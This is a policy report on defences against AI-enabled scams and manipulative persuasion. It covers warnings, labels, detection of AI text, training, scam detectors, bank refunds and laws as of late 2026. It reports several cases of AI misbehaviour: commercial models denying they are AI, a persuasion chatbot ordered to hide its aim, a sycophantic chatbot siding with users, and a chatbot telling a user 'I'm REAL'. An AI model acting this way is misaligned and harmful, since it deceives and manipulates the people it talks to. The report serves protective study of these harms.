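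There is only weak evidence that the notice deployers use most, a general statement that AI can make mistakes, protects users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes a trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific falsehoods.

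The reminder in the law-test experiment did better, perhaps because it appeared with each piece of advice and included instructions on what to do. It did not clearly improve how people used advice in a second task, estimating quantities. The effect may also fade, since people learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A tax chatbot, for example, could warn users that it often gets recently changed rules wrong. The deployer is best placed to write such a warning because it can test where the system fails.

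Jones and colleagues found that telling people about a chatbot's past errors also works, while the small payments for accuracy that Marcoccia and colleagues offered helped only a little. Outside the laboratory, a deployer could provide some feedback by contacting users when it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong. The laboratory results suggest this is worth testing.

### Recognising text that AI wrote

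People are bad at recognising generated text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to distinguish AI-written personal profiles from ones written by people on dating, job and holiday-rental sites. In the main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped.

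Participants relied on misleading clues. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, although it was more common in the human profiles. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although AI profiles mentioned family just as often. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles that matched these expectations, readers judged 66% of them human, compared with 52% of the profiles people had written. The models were much weaker than today's, so telling AI profiles from human ones is probably harder now.

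In daily life, most readers don't consider whether AI wrote a message. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-written messages, such as an apology sent by email. Molnar explained in The Conversation that participants who knew AI had written a message often thought the sender lazy or insincere. But those who had no information about the author judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had written it. People who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious. Molnar told PsyPost that university teachers, who now routinely look for AI in students' work, may not be typical of readers.

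Recognising generated text would offer only limited protection against fraud, because many honest people use chatbots to improve their messages and scammers can write lies without one. Someone considering an online friend's investment tip needs to know whether the friend is trying to defraud them, and they can't learn much about that from the style of the messages.

### Labels and disclosed aims

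Labelling a text as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by almost 10 points out of 100. Labelling the author as an expert AI model changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. The results make an effect larger than about two points unlikely.

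Earlier results are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones credited to a person, especially an expert. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people thought less of creators they believed had used AI, but judged the content no differently.

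Labels also have little effect in conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. At least 98% of the people in each group realised they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

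A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This disclosure cut the effect to 6.3 points. It also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to disclose such instructions voluntarily, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that any disclosure rule should be binding and open to audit.

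A general warning may work almost as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two trials with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation about politics with an AI model, some participants read that people can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across the trials, the warnings cut attitude change by about 48%, or roughly 2 to 3.5 points out of 100. In the second trial, also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

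These results don't show that people became better at telling true claims from false ones. A warning that halves the influence of a dishonest campaign may also halve the influence of a chatbot debunking a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand leave this question to future work.

Warnings may also work less well when people like what the chatbot tells them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about a quarrel they had had with someone, and the chatbot was instructed to take their side. A warning about flattery changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The political chatbots mostly argued against people's existing views, so people had a reason to resist once they knew the chatbots' aim. The readers who chose sponsored books had no such reason, and labels and a warning made little difference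 to their choices either.

### Whether criminals would label anything

Criminals are unlikely to obey labelling laws, because a gang already committing fraud has little to fear from a fine for a missing label. The laws may even help the gang if people come to assume that unlabelled content is genuine. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images.

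Supporters of labelling reply that the law can put the duty on companies that have something to lose. The commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested denied being AI. If developers trained their models never to do this, a scammer who connected one directly to a victim could no longer rely on it to deny being AI. Labelling laws also cover organisations that aren't criminal, such as political campaigns and companies with chatbot personas like Billie.

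This reply works for automated conversations on commercial services, but not for a scammer who pastes a chatbot's text into his own messages or runs a freely available model on his own computer. Labelling laws are therefore better suited to legitimate businesses than to organised fraud.

### Training and scam detectors

Scam-awareness training applies whether or not a criminal used AI, but the best evidence on it is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training when they fell for an email failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Most spent a minute or less on the training page. Better courses might do more, but people would have to finish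 them.

Simple habits might help more than lessons in spotting fakes. A family can agree on a code word to ask for when a relative calls in distress. This should work however good the cloned voice is, though a frightened parent may forget to ask. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* reports on a survey of 1,500 adults by Malwarebytes, a security company. In it, 85% said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content, but relatively few had taken a measure like this.

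AI can also look for scams. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes a system that reads a conversation and predicts what a scammer would write next. If the stranger's next message closely matches the prediction, the user can see that it follows a familiar script. The system also scores how likely the conversation is to be a scam, and a reasoning model explains the signs. Tan and colleagues report that the system substantially improved detection, particularly of job scams, though they measured whether people recognised scams and not whether they lost money. They also report that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to its help.

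Because scams are rare, a detector that runs on everyone's messages can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are scams, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would raise 1,089 alarms, only 8% of them real, and users would soon ignore them. Romance-baiting is even harder to detect because most of the messages are friendly. A detector would do better to interrupt only when something rarer happens, such as a request for money.

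### Account bans, payment delays and refunds

AI companies ban accounts they catch being used for fraud or propaganda. In August 2025 Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude's help with romance scams. Closing a service like that can inconvenience many scammers at once. But companies report how many operations they disrupt, which doesn't show how much less money the scammers take. Those who lose access can switch to another company or run a model on their own hardware, so a ban probably hinders them only for a short time.

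Most scams still require a payment, which gives banks a chance to intervene. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to talk to someone other than the scammer. Delays could also harm honest customers, for example by making them lose a house purchase.

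A delay does not help much if the victim still trusts the scammer when it ends. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank staff failed to talk customers out of transfers to probable fraudsters. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, initially for up to 30 days. This protects people who won't listen to warnings, but it also lets the police overrule adults' decisions about their own money.

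Britain also makes banks refund victims who were tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that holds the scammer's account has a financial reason to close it. This puts pressure on the mules, whom gangs still need even when AI writes their messages at little cost. American federal law generally makes banks refund transfers that a thief makes from a customer's account, but not transfers that a scammer persuades the customer to make.

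The British regulator reported that in the rules' first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in the cases covered. This shows that the rules moved losses from victims to banks, but not that they prevented scams. Critics worry that people will be less careful if they expect a refund. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to compare scam attempts and payments at affected banks with similar payments that the rules don't cover.

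The refund rules cover only transfers to an account that somebody else controls. Romance-baiting scams often have the victim send money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange first and then pass it on, so the rules don't cover the bank transfer.

### The law in December 2026

The main laws differ in whom they bind and what they require.

| Rule | Who must do what | In force since | Evidence of its effect |
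|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Nobody may sell or use an AI system that distorts people's decisions through manipulative or deceptive techniques and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | February 2025 | Not measured |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 | A similar label did not reduce persuasion in a trial |
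| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot that hides its identity to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | July 2019 | Not measured |
| New York's companion chatbot law | Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours in long conversations | November 2025 | Not measured |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operators must state clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it human | January 2026 | Not measured |
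| Britain's refund rules | Banks must refund victims of covered scams up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud | October 2024 | Victims got back 88% of covered losses; effect on the number of scams not established |

The EU's ban on manipulation comes closest to covering both routes, because it applies to a system's effect as well as its purpose. One example in the European Commission's guidelines is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban requires significant harm, so it probably excludes many small nudges, such as a chatbot steering shoppers towards a slightly worse laptop. It will also often be hard to prove that someone would have decided differently without the manipulation.

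The duty to disclose AI addresses a narrower problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their trial in the week before it took effect, using a prominent label based on the EU's own design. This is good evidence that such labels won't make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive to people who already know it is an AI, but much weaker evidence about people who don't. A label could matter a great deal to someone as confused as Wongbandue was.

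Even so, the American rules might not have helped him. His chat opened with an AI notice and was so short that a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. A Utah rule is more relevant because it requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to disclose this when a customer clearly asks. The rule covers consumer transactions, so it may not apply to a free chat with a flirtatious persona. Extending it to every chatbot would forbid the reply "I'm REAL", and regulators could check compliance by asking chatbots whether they are AI.
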